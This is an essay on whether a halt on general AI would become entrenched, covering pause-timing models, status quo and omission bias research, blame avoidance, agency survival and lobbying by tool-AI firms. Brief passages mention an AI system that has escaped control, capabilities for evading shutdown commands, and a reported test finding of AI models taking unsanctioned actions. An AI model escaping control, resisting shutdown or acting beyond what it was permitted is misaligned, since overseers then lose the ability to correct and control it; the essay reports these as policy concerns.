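A halt may be most vulnerable politically in its first year, when general AI companies would still have their staff, money and lobbyists. If it survived, some of these companies might close or turn to narrower products, and the makers of permitted tools would have a stronger interest in keeping it. The halt could therefore become harder to repeal over time, even though better chips and methods would also make it harder to enforce.

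### What an overlong pause would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". His model compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the deaths from ordinary causes that would occur while people waited for it, and counts only the interests of people already alive.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33% if superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years.

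Waiting can still be better than launching immediately, because safety research reduces the risk from launching. Suppose that risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. On Bostrom's assumptions about death rates, waiting is worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk is just under 20%. After that, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years, and very slow safety progress often shortens it because there is little to gain by waiting.

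If this model is right, an entrenched pause could do great harm just by lasting past the best date. But the result depends largely on leaving out future generations. Bostrom notes that earlier work, including his own, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely and future people counted too. Someone who gives future people great weight could accept his arithmetic and still want a halt that lasted for decades.

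### A short pause as preparation for a long one

Some supporters of a pause intend it to be extended. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour a halt that would begin with a pause of months to years and lead to a moratorium lasting years, decades or centuries. An emergency phase might come first if a dangerous system had already escaped control.

The short pause would allow time to build what the long one needs, including international agreements, monitoring of AI chips and institutions to enforce the rules. If American companies had a large enough lead, the United States could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate with China. If not, both countries would have to stop together. Narrow AI for fields such as biology and medicine would remain legal, and the list of permitted activities would grow as scientists understood AI better. Governments could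 lift the moratorium once there was "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher expect that reaching this point would take years or decades of work.

Some proponents of a halt to dangerous AI development want it to withstand changes of government. They ask what would make it sturdier than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later, and suggest dismantling the supply chain for AI chips as one way to lengthen the time a country would need to restart development. These are proposals for deliberate entrenchment, which Levinson and Sachs point out can serve the public, for example by protecting a sound long-term commitment from short-sighted decisions. Entrenchment can also stop a later majority from correcting a mistake, and a moratorium designed to survive elections would be hard to remove whether or not the reason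 for it still held.

A legislator who would vote for a six-month pause but not for a decades-long moratorium has good reason to vote against the pause if its supporters describe it as the first stage of one. Hiding the longer plan would be worse, since legislators would be approving a different policy from the one its supporters intended. A pause law could reduce the problem by requiring a separate vote, with its own evidence, before the moratorium began. Legislators could then support the pause without committing to the moratorium, although by the second vote some firms would already have made investments that depend on the restriction.

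## Blame and status quo bias against lifting restrictions

Besides the firms that have invested around a restriction, officials and voters may want to keep it. Officials may fear being blamed if they lift it and something goes wrong, and voters may simply prefer the rules they already live under.

Blame asymmetry is the tendency to blame officials more for harm that follows the lifting of a rule than for benefits lost by keeping it. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs because it is current. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. Both biases are errors in reasoning, but blame asymmetry can influence even an official who reasons perfectly, because it changes what the official stands to lose.

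Omission bias, status quo bias and blame asymmetry all favour keeping a ban that has no end date, so it is hard to tell which one is at work. With an expiry date, they can favour different outcomes. If a halt on general AI will lapse unless Congress renews it, omission bias favours letting it lapse, because renewal requires action. Status quo bias favours renewal if people have come to see the halt as normal. Blame asymmetry also favours renewal, since voters could still blame legislators who let the halt lapse shortly before a disaster.

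### A worked example

Suppose relaxing a rule brings society a benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of a harm of 100. The expected harm is 5, so society gains 5 on average. The official who decides gets credit for a tenth of the benefit and blame for all of the harm. Relaxing the rule is therefore worth 1 − 5 = −4 to the official on average, so the official keeps the rule.

Society gains from relaxing the rule if the chance of harm is below 10%, but the official gains only if it is below 1%. Between those figures, the official keeps a rule that society would be better off without. The official's small share of the benefit does not cause this by itself, because someone who received a tenth of both the credit and the blame would gain 0.5 by relaxing the rule, and would do so.

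An official who relaxed 20 such rules would bring society an average gain of 100. But if the risks were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one decision ended in harm, and the public might remember only the harmful outcome.

Showing that 5% was a reasonable risk may not reduce the blame much. In experiments on counter-terrorism, the blame people assigned after an attack depended on how severe and upsetting it was, and hardly at all on how likely it had been.

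### How politicians avoid blame

Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians may keep a subject off the agenda, pass the decision to somebody else, find a scapegoat or join whichever side is winning. Under an AI halt, a committee chair might never schedule a repeal bill, or Congress might ask a scientific board to decide.

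Weaver also argues that politicians sometimes give up discretion even when using it could win them credit. Some legislators might therefore welcome a halt that expired automatically, since nobody would have to vote to lift it.

Voters may be more forgiving than politicians fear. Wenzelburger (2014) reports in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* that research has found no systematic punishment of governments that cut welfare benefits, a standard example of a politically risky policy. That could be because governments only make cuts they expect to survive. Either way, an official who overestimates the blame for lifting a restriction will still keep it.

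### Experiments on status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students. Each question described a decision and listed the options. In the neutral version every option was new, and in the other versions one option was already the status quo.

In one question, students decided how to invest an inheritance. When the options were a moderate-risk and a high-risk company, 40% chose the high-risk one if neither was presented as the existing investment. If the inheritance was already invested in the high-risk company, 56% kept it there, although they were told that the costs of switching were insignificant.

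Across the whole questionnaire, the results fitted two equations:

- share choosing an option already in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version
- share choosing an option when another is in place = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

An option that 40% would choose afresh is therefore chosen by about 50% when it is already in place and 33% when a rival is. If this carried over to politics, a halt that only 40% of voters would adopt today could have the support of half of them once it was in force. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer their election example only as a metaphor, and the students in the experiment made hypothetical decisions with no money at stake.

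The question closest to regulation asked students to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They all saw the same demand figures but read different accounts of the previous commissioner's allocation. Students who read that the town had received 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average, and those who read that it had received 300,000 gave it 200,000. Less than a quarter of the difference between the previous allocations therefore carried over into the students' own. Some of that effect may have been sensible, because a predecessor's choice is evidence about what works.

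The effect was less reliable when students had set the status quo themselves. In an exercise on leasing aircraft for two successive years, only two of four versions showed a significant bias.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real health insurance choices at Harvard. In 1986, 9.8% of new enrollees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 31% of other employees, and the gap appeared in every age group. Some older employees may have had good reason to stay, since Blue Cross let them choose their own doctor. When it introduced a cheaper plan with the same freedom, many of them switched.

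The laboratory result has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American online participants, that repeated four of the original questions. Responses to three of the four strongly supported the bias.

### Experiments on omission bias

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it, but its side effects kill some children. They asked the students for the highest vaccine death rate the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 would save lives overall, yet 23% would tolerate no deaths and 57% named a rate between 1 and 8. Only 9% accepted a rate of 9 or 10.

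The students objected mainly to killing children who would otherwise have lived. When told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the maximum rate.

Students in another experiment learned that only certain children could die from the vaccine, but that no test could identify them. The overall death rate was the same as before, yet 12 students became less willing to vaccinate and only 2 became more willing. People deciding whether to lift an AI halt may similarly know that some systems could be dangerous and that nobody can reliably tell which. Drawing attention to the missing test might make them more cautious even if their estimate of the overall risk had not changed.

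These experiments were small, and in some of them the answer scale ended close to the point at which the vaccine stopped saving lives, so careless answers would mostly have looked like omission bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether such studies show a bias towards inaction at all. A meta-analysis by the psychologists Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman (2022) pooled 21 samples and found a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, which suggests that the public's omission bias is a bigger problem for officials than their own.

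Officials may not share the bias. Ritov and Baron note that most of their subjects did not show it, and that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias. The head of an AI regulator is in such a position and might feel obliged to act.

People's judgments of a decision also depend on what they learn afterwards. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people preferred changing a production process to leaving it alone until they learned that leaving it would have turned out even better. Everybody can see the result of lifting an AI halt, but while a halt remains, nobody can see what general AI would have done unless another country develops it.

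### Accountability and a new drug

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, ran the experiment closest to lifting a safety rule. Subjects judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. The experiment varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether subjects felt accountable for their decisions. Subjects were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. When a drug not yet on sale posed a moderate or high risk, accountable subjects were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else, although the drug would have saved many more lives than it took.

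Tetlock and Boettger explain this by loss aversion and blame avoidance reinforcing each other. The accountable subjects also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so they were not just lazy. But refusing a new drug is different from keeping an old ban. Researchers testing this for an AI halt would have to tell some subjects that the halt was already in place and others that it was only proposed, then compare how much each group blamed an official for the same accident.

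### Voters who do not know whether they will gain

A majority can vote against a change that would benefit most voters, even if no voter is biased and no official fears blame. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows how, with trade reform as its main case. The example below applies the paper's arithmetic to a vote on lifting an AI halt.

Of 100 voters, 40 work in industries that will certainly benefit, and each of them will gain $200. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain $200 and 40 will lose $200, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in. The average result for these 60 voters is:

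(20 × 200 − 40 × 200) / 60 = −$67

All 60 therefore vote against lifting the halt, which stays in place by 60 votes to 40. If everyone had known their own result, the vote would have been 60 to 40 for lifting it, and society as a whole would have gained $4,000.

The winners could in theory promise to compensate the losers, which would cost $8,000 out of total gains of $12,000. But the voters would have to believe that a future government would keep the promise after the halt ended.

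Uncertainty can also lead voters to approve a change that most of them will regret. But they then find out how it affects them and can reverse it, whereas voters who reject a good change learn nothing that would make them reconsider. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore expect a bias towards the status quo over time. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the strongest defenders of open trade.

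Reversal may be harder in practice. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a later comment in the American Economic Review, points out that a reform gives people a reason to move into activities that benefit from it. They may then vote to keep a reform that they would have rejected had they known the outcome. If an AI halt were lifted, workers and firms could likewise come to depend on general AI and resist restoring the halt. Restoring it also could not undo a catastrophe that general AI had already caused.

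### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

Bostrom and Ord applied the reversal test to drugs or genetic changes that would raise human intelligence. For AI, the quantity could be the amount of computation that a law lets developers use for training. A regulator who opposes raising the cap should say whether lowering it would be an improvement. The regulator could consistently answer that the cap is already too high, or give evidence that the risk rises sharply just above the present limit. Defending the exact number without such evidence would be suspicious, especially since better training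 methods would have let developers train more capable models under the same cap every year.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test for people who are sure that a change in either direction would be bad. Suppose cyberattacks led a government to release a defensive AI system just to keep networks as secure as they had been. If the attacks later stopped and the system stayed in place, networks would be more secure than before the attacks. If the government would then keep the system rather than withdraw it to bring security back down to its old level, there is a strong case for releasing it even without the attacks.

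Jacob Nebel argued in the journal *Ethics* in 2015 that many supposed cases of status quo bias may be rational if people have reason to preserve valuable things because they already exist. That reason, an idea associated with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, could justify caution about general AI if the technology threatened existing communities or ways of working. It is harder to see why it would protect a cap on computation, which has no value apart from its effects.

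A more practical objection is that raising and lowering a cap may not be symmetrical. A regulator can lower a cap and raise it again next year, but may be unable to recall a dangerous model trained under a higher cap. Someone could therefore reasonably demand more evidence for raising the cap than for lowering it. Bostrom and Ord allow for such reasons, because the test only shifts the burden of explanation.

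### Drug approval

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by rejecting one that works. Patients injured by an approved drug can be identified and may sue. When patients die waiting for a drug that was wrongly rejected, their families usually never learn that it would have saved them. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became a national hero for withholding approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries, and President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962. Probably no reviewer has become as famous for approving a good drug quickly.

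If blame made regulators too cautious, we would expect their standards of evidence to be stricter than patients' interests require. The usual standard gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5% chance of approval. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tested whether this is too strict in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They used data on death and disability to estimate the harm from approving a drug that doesn't work and from rejecting one that does, then calculated the standard that would do patients the least harm overall.

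The best standard depended on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, it would have allowed about a 25% chance of error. For prostate cancer, which is often less deadly, it would have allowed under 2%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient. Fear of blame should have pushed the FDA towards excessive caution in both cases, so the pattern looks more like a single convention applied to very different diseases.

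This is only a partial test, because the FDA does not always follow the 2.5% convention and its reviewers can accept weaker evidence when patients have no alternative. That flexibility is partly a result of political pressure. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency adopted a faster approval route for drugs against serious diseases. The people harmed by delay had become identifiable and organised, so the agency could now also be blamed for keeping a drug off the market.

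### Shoes and liquids at airports

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began requiring passengers to remove their shoes in August 2006 and dropped the general requirement in July 2025, almost 19 years later.

Also in August 2006, British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners with liquid explosives. The United States banned almost all liquids from aircraft cabins on 10 August and began to allow containers of up to 100 ml on 26 September. That limit was still in force when the shoe rule ended. In Britain, Edinburgh and Birmingham airports began to allow containers of up to two litres in July 2025, after installing scanners that could examine liquids inside a bag.

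Blame asymmetry may help explain why the shoe rule lasted so long. The rule delayed each passenger by only a minute or two, but a successful shoe bombing after it was lifted could have ended officials' careers. The TSA also had a technical reason to keep the rule, because many of its checkpoints could not detect explosives in shoes, and the government credited better screening when it ended the rule. Still, most European airports managed without making everyone take off their shoes, and from 2011 the TSA itself exempted young children and many passengers it had vetted in advance.

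The total ban on liquids lasted less than seven weeks, even though a successful attack after its relaxation would have been just as embarrassing. It was much more disruptive than the rule on taking off shoes, and an easy compromise was available. A halt on general AI might resemble the total ban if businesses felt its costs every day, or the shoe rule if most people had never used what the halt forbade.

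The TSA's attempt to relax another rule shows the effect of blame more directly. In March 2013 it announced that passengers could soon carry small knives, which it no longer considered a serious threat to the aircraft. Flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected, and the agency abandoned the plan in June. The objectors had a point, because officials had left out the risk to cabin crew, whom locked cockpit doors don't protect.

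### When caution is rational

An official who keeps a restriction may be right to do so. Suppose that, in the worked example, waiting a year would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8 but show for certain whether the harm would happen. Relaxing the rule now is worth 5 on average. Waiting, and then relaxing it only if it is safe, is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so an impartial official would wait.

This advantage comes entirely from what the official learns. If the official learned nothing from the year's research, relaxing the rule afterward would be worth 8 − 5 = 3, and relaxing it at once would have been better. Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to keep an AI halt while safety research is making progress. It is a weaker reason when the research has stalled, unless the harm is so large that lifting the halt would have a negative expected value in any year.

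The size of the possible harm also makes officials' motives hard to judge. An official who takes all of the blame and a tenth of the credit behaves like an impartial official who thinks the harm would be ten times as large. People's estimates of the worst that general AI could do differ by far more than a factor of ten, so keeping a halt is not in itself evidence of blame avoidance. It would be more revealing to ask officials what evidence would change their minds and whether they are paying for research that could produce it. An official who fears a catastrophe wants to know how likely it is, but one who fears blame may prefer not to commission a study that could force a decision.

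### Pressure to relax

Officials in charge of AI would also face blame for keeping a restriction. Amodei's warning that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first gives politicians a visible threat to fear, and President Trump already opposes rules that might slow the industry. Chip makers, data-centre builders and investors would know what a halt was costing them, whereas patients who never hear of a rejected drug don't know what they have lost.

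Suppose that in the worked example the public would blame the official for keeping the rule if a rival country took the lead, and that this gives keeping the rule an expected value of −12 to the official. Relaxing the rule is worth −4, so the official relaxes it. The official would still relax it if the chance of harm were 12%, because relaxing would then be worth 1 − 12 = −11. In that case society would lose 2 on average, unless the rival's lead would have done enough real damage to outweigh the loss.

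Political pressure to keep or lift a restriction may change with events. After an accident involving AI, the public would probably be readier to blame whoever had relaxed a rule. News that a foreign laboratory had overtaken the American ones could make keeping the rule the riskier choice for a politician. Neither event would necessarily be good evidence of whether the restricted systems had become safe.

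## Whether enforcement agencies defend the bans they enforce

Officials who fear blame have a personal reason to keep a restriction. The agency that enforces it may have an institutional reason too, because lifting the restriction could cost the agency its budget, its staff or its existence. Applied to a ban on general AI, the argument runs:

1. Agencies try to survive and grow.
2. An agency built around a ban loses its purpose when the ban ends.
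3. The agency produces much of the evidence on which legislators decide whether to renew the ban.
4. The agency will therefore use its influence to favour renewal.

### What agencies try to protect

The best-known version of the first premise comes from William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the US Defense Department. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that officials try to maximise their agency's budget because pay, power and prestige tend to rise with it. In his model, the agency knows what its work costs and the legislature does not, so the agency can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a whole programme at a single price.

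Suppose an agency inspects AI laboratories during a halt. The first inspection is worth 100 to the legislature, each further one is worth 1 less, and each costs 40. The legislature would do best with about 60 inspections. But 120 inspections are worth about 4,800 in total and cost 4,800, so the legislature would accept them rather than have none. The agency proposes 120 and gets about twice the budget that would be best for the legislature.

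This agency is too large, but the legislature would still close it if the danger faded until even the most valuable inspection was worth less than 40, because no programme would then be worth its cost. An obsolete ban can survive only if the agency can also mislead the legislature about the danger, so the third premise matters more than the first.

The evidence that officials maximise budgets is weak. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that US federal employees gained little or no extra pay when their agencies grew. Niskanen later revised his theory, arguing that officials care about what is left of the budget after paying for the work. Some agencies also turn work down. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared drug money would corrupt his agents.

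Hoover's choice better fits the account of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, Carpenter argues that agencies protect their reputation among the people who judge them, such as legislators, scientists, companies and journalists. A good reputation gives an agency independence, because politicians hesitate to overrule it. It also makes an agency careful about decisions it cannot reverse without admitting a mistake.

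The two theories predict different behaviour as a ban nears its end:

| If ending the ban means that the agency... | Niskanen | Carpenter |
|---|---|---|
| closes | It opposes ending the ban | It may support ending the ban if the experts it respects think the ban is obsolete |
| starts licensing what it used to forbid, with a larger budget | It supports ending the ban | It may oppose ending the ban if one bad licence could ruin its name |
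| keeps its budget but loses an unpopular duty | It does not mind | It supports ending the ban |

Carpenter's theory is more realistic but harder to test. An agency has several audiences, and almost any decision will please one of them.

### How often agencies close

If agencies were good at protecting themselves, few would close, and Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that few did. Of 175 organisations that existed inside US federal departments in 1923, only 27 had gone by 1973. That is about 15% in fifty years, or roughly one in 300 each year. By 1973, another 246 organisations had joined the 148 survivors.

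David Lewis reached a very different figure in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had closed by the end of the period.

Most of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman and Lewis chose their samples. Kaufman compared two lists made fifty years apart, so he missed every organisation that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as the Office of Price Administration, which ran wartime rationing. His 175 organisations had also already survived their early years, and all sat inside established departments. Lewis included independent and short-lived agencies and followed each one from its creation. Reorganisations complicate any such count, because an agency can disappear from the records while its staff carry on under another name.

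Lewis's figure is the better guide for a new AI agency. He also found that political turnover was a main cause of closures, and that agencies were at greater risk once politicians hostile to them gained power. In a later book he reported that agencies with more protection from presidential control lasted longer. A Department of Artificial Intelligence under a secretary the president could dismiss would have little of that protection.

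Neither study measured whether bans survive, and enforcement staff can outlast the ban they enforce. The United States prohibited alcohol in 1920 and had a Bureau of Prohibition by 1927. The states ratified repeal in December 1933 through specially elected conventions, in which the bureau had no vote. The Treasury then used many of the same agents to collect taxes on legal alcohol.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

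The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled US airlines' fares and routes from 1938. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. In the early 1970s it also ran an unofficial moratorium on new routes. Its record up to that point supports the argument that agencies defend their restrictions.

In 1976 the board's chairman, John Robson, told Congress that the board now favoured less regulation. Robson's successor, appointed by President Carter in 1977, was Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who had written a standard textbook on regulation. Kahn let airlines cut fares and add routes, and he lobbied for the Airline Deregulation Act, which Carter signed in October 1978. The Act phased out the board's powers over routes and fares and closed the board at the end of 1984. The Department of Transportation took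 over its remaining duties, such as subsidies for flights to small towns.

Niskanen's theory cannot easily explain why the head of an agency would campaign for its abolition. Carpenter's can, since Kahn's reputation depended on the opinion of other economists, most of whom thought the board kept fares too high. But Kahn was an outsider with a university career to return to, and Carter, who wanted deregulation, chose him for that reason. Kahn's example is better evidence that a president can change an agency's position than that agencies give up their powers voluntarily.

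Legislators could also compare regulated fares with those of airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which were outside the board's control and charged far less. No such comparison would exist for general AI unless another country allowed the technology. Congress could also have restored the airline rules if deregulation had gone badly, but the harm from lifting an AI halt might be irreversible.

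### Control of the evidence

Some agencies both enforce a ban and assess the case for lifting it. The usual example is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which enforces the federal ban on cannabis and rules on petitions to relax it. The Bureau of Prohibition had no comparable role in repeal, so its interest in keeping the ban had little effect on the outcome.

An AI regulator would probably have more influence over the evidence than most agencies do. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the department would monitor frontier (most capable) AI systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of capabilities such as evading shutdown commands. Independent researchers would struggle to check its findings without access to the same systems.

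An agency can control the evidence without being dishonest, because it can decide which dangers to test for, how many tests to run and whether to study a system's benefits at all. If it looks only for danger, the file it sends to Congress will contain little else. A legislator who reads that file might reasonably vote to renew the ban.

### How the incentives would work for AI

The Sanders and Casar pause ends when the new department is ready, so the department influences the date. Its budget gives it little reason to delay. After the pause, it would still have the permanent superintelligence ban to enforce, and it would also have models to review, which would justify more staff. Niskanen's theory therefore predicts that it would hurry. Carpenter's theory predicts more hesitation, because an accident involving a model the department had approved would look like the department's failure. But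 years without any rules would make it look incompetent, and Congress controls its money.

A department that wanted to grow might put more effort into widening the ban than into prolonging the pause. The bill covers systems that developers could "easily" modify to match human performance, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The department would most likely be the one to judge which systems meet those descriptions.

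Amodei's proposed waiting period gives an agency more direct control over timing, since the agency could extend the wait "substantially", in the wording Häggström quotes. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, Amodei has in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI, to set capability thresholds and block models. CAISI has other work, so it would not need an extension to survive, but it might want one to avoid blame for a model it had let through.

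Companies would press the agency both for and against extending a ban. Amodei said in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A long extension could erase much of the leading company's advantage, so that company would oppose it, while its rivals might quietly support it.

In November 2026, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He argued that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also warned that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories shape the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his remarks second-hand.

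The objection is partly fair. According to Hot Air's summary, the power to block a model would be subject to "a defined administrative process", and a company could normally challenge an American agency's order in court. But judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and a lawsuit over a 90-day extension could easily outlast it. Congress could cut the agency's budget, though that would also weaken its safety work. A cap on the total length of extensions would answer Le Pogam more directly, but it would let some models through before anyone understood them.

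His two complaints are also about different failures. A regulator that serves itself might keep companies waiting for no good reason, while one that serves the largest companies might readily approve their models and obstruct everyone else's. Protecting officials from industry pressure would help with the second problem but could worsen the first.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expects delay even if regulators have no bad motive. In August 2026 he called a proposed body for testing and approving models a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that the FDA takes years to approve products. Clinical trials take up most of that time, and the FDA's own review of a new drug usually takes about a year or less. An understaffed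 AI agency could still create a long queue, and more funding would shorten it more than any change in incentives would.

### The bodies that already exist

Existing AI agencies mostly test or supervise. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models by agreement with their developers and cannot forbid anything. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies largely on voluntary access. According to Freedom Bunker, the institute's testers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models across 122 test runs in late July 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute can publish such findings but has no legal power to stop a company from using the model.

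The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement of the Act's outright bans on practices such as social scoring.

Bodies that test AI models have little reason to defend a halt, because it would leave them with fewer new models to test. Their more likely weakness is dependence on the companies that give them access. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related criticism of Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, pointing out that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical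 of the industry, similarly traces the FDA's power to its control over which drugs can reach the market. Giving CAISI the power to block models would solve that problem, but CAISI would then have decisions to defend, and its tests would no longer be neutral evidence about them.

Leaving the power without an agency is also dangerous. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, from its two most capable models, and the company said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for everyone. An opinion article, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, criticizes the lack of rules on who could give such an order and on what evidence. An agency with published procedures would at least give Anthropic something to appeal against.

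### Separating enforcement from review

The simplest remedy is to have one body enforce the ban and another assess whether it is still needed. American aviation works roughly this way. The Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent since 1975, investigates crashes and can criticise those rules. The board cannot change a rule, but the government must respond formally to its recommendations within 90 days.

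A separate reviewer is only useful if it can see the evidence. Freedom Bunker reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic's development work in 2026 with the company's permission, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A law could let the reviewer see the enforcement agency's raw test results and order its own tests. Choosing who sits on the reviewing body is a separate problem, since reviewers have interests too.

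Congress could also give the enforcement agency duties that outlast the ban, such as testing permitted systems or investigating accidents. Staff would then have less to lose when the ban ended, as the Treasury's alcohol agents did after Prohibition. But a large department can keep a ban at little expense, so nobody may bother to question it. Funding each duty separately would at least show legislators how much the ban costs.

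Deadlines put pressure on an agency that prefers to wait, but they can lead to worse decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to complete its reviews by set dates. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. An AI agency with a 90-day limit might likewise approve a model on day 89 because it had run out of time.

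A president could also appoint somebody like Kahn who is willing to end an obsolete ban, and this would need no new law. But the same power would let a president appoint someone who ends a necessary ban too early.

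## Tool-AI firms as a lobby for keeping a ban

When Alfred Kahn set out to deregulate the airlines, most large airlines opposed him because the rules protected them from competition. A ban on general AI could give some companies a similar interest in keeping it. A firm that sells a translation program or software for reading X-rays would no longer have to compete with a general system that did the same job. Its extra profit would be a rent, meaning profit that exists only because a rule keeps competitors out.

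### How firms come to support rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new entrants, help against substitutes, or fixed prices. Cash has the drawback that every new entrant would claim a share. Butter producers wanted help against substitutes when they tried to suppress margarine, and a ban on general AI would give tool-AI firms the same help without their having to ask.

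Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits where rail journeys were short. For four-wheeled trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for every extra 100 miles in the average rail journey. Limits were also higher where farmers had more trucks and where roads were better, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation between states. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, and more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later offered a less absolute version of the theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

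Drawing on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Stigler concluded that compact groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Suppose a ban on general AI costs 300 million customers $3 billion a year, of which $2 billion becomes extra profit for ten toolmakers and $1 billion is lost because the tools do some jobs less well. Each customer loses $10 a year and has little reason to write to Congress, while each firm gains $200 million and can afford a full-time lobbying office. These figures, and those in the next two parts of this section, are illustrative.

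Firms that profit from a rule rarely defend it on that ground. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how Baptists lobbied for laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down their legal competitors. The two groups did not have to cooperate. With a ban on general AI, toolmakers would be the bootleggers, and campaigners who sincerely fear the technology would be the Baptists. If a reviewer discovers that toolmakers profit from the ban, that is not evidence about whether the technology is dangerous.

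### Whether the rent would last

A ban on general AI would remove a substitute for tool AI, but it would not stop new tool companies from entering the market. They would enter as long as profits were unusually high, and competition would lower prices until the excess profits were gone. Stigler noted the same problem with tariffs, which protect an industry for long only if newcomers cannot enter freely or if production needs something scarce, such as land with oil under it.

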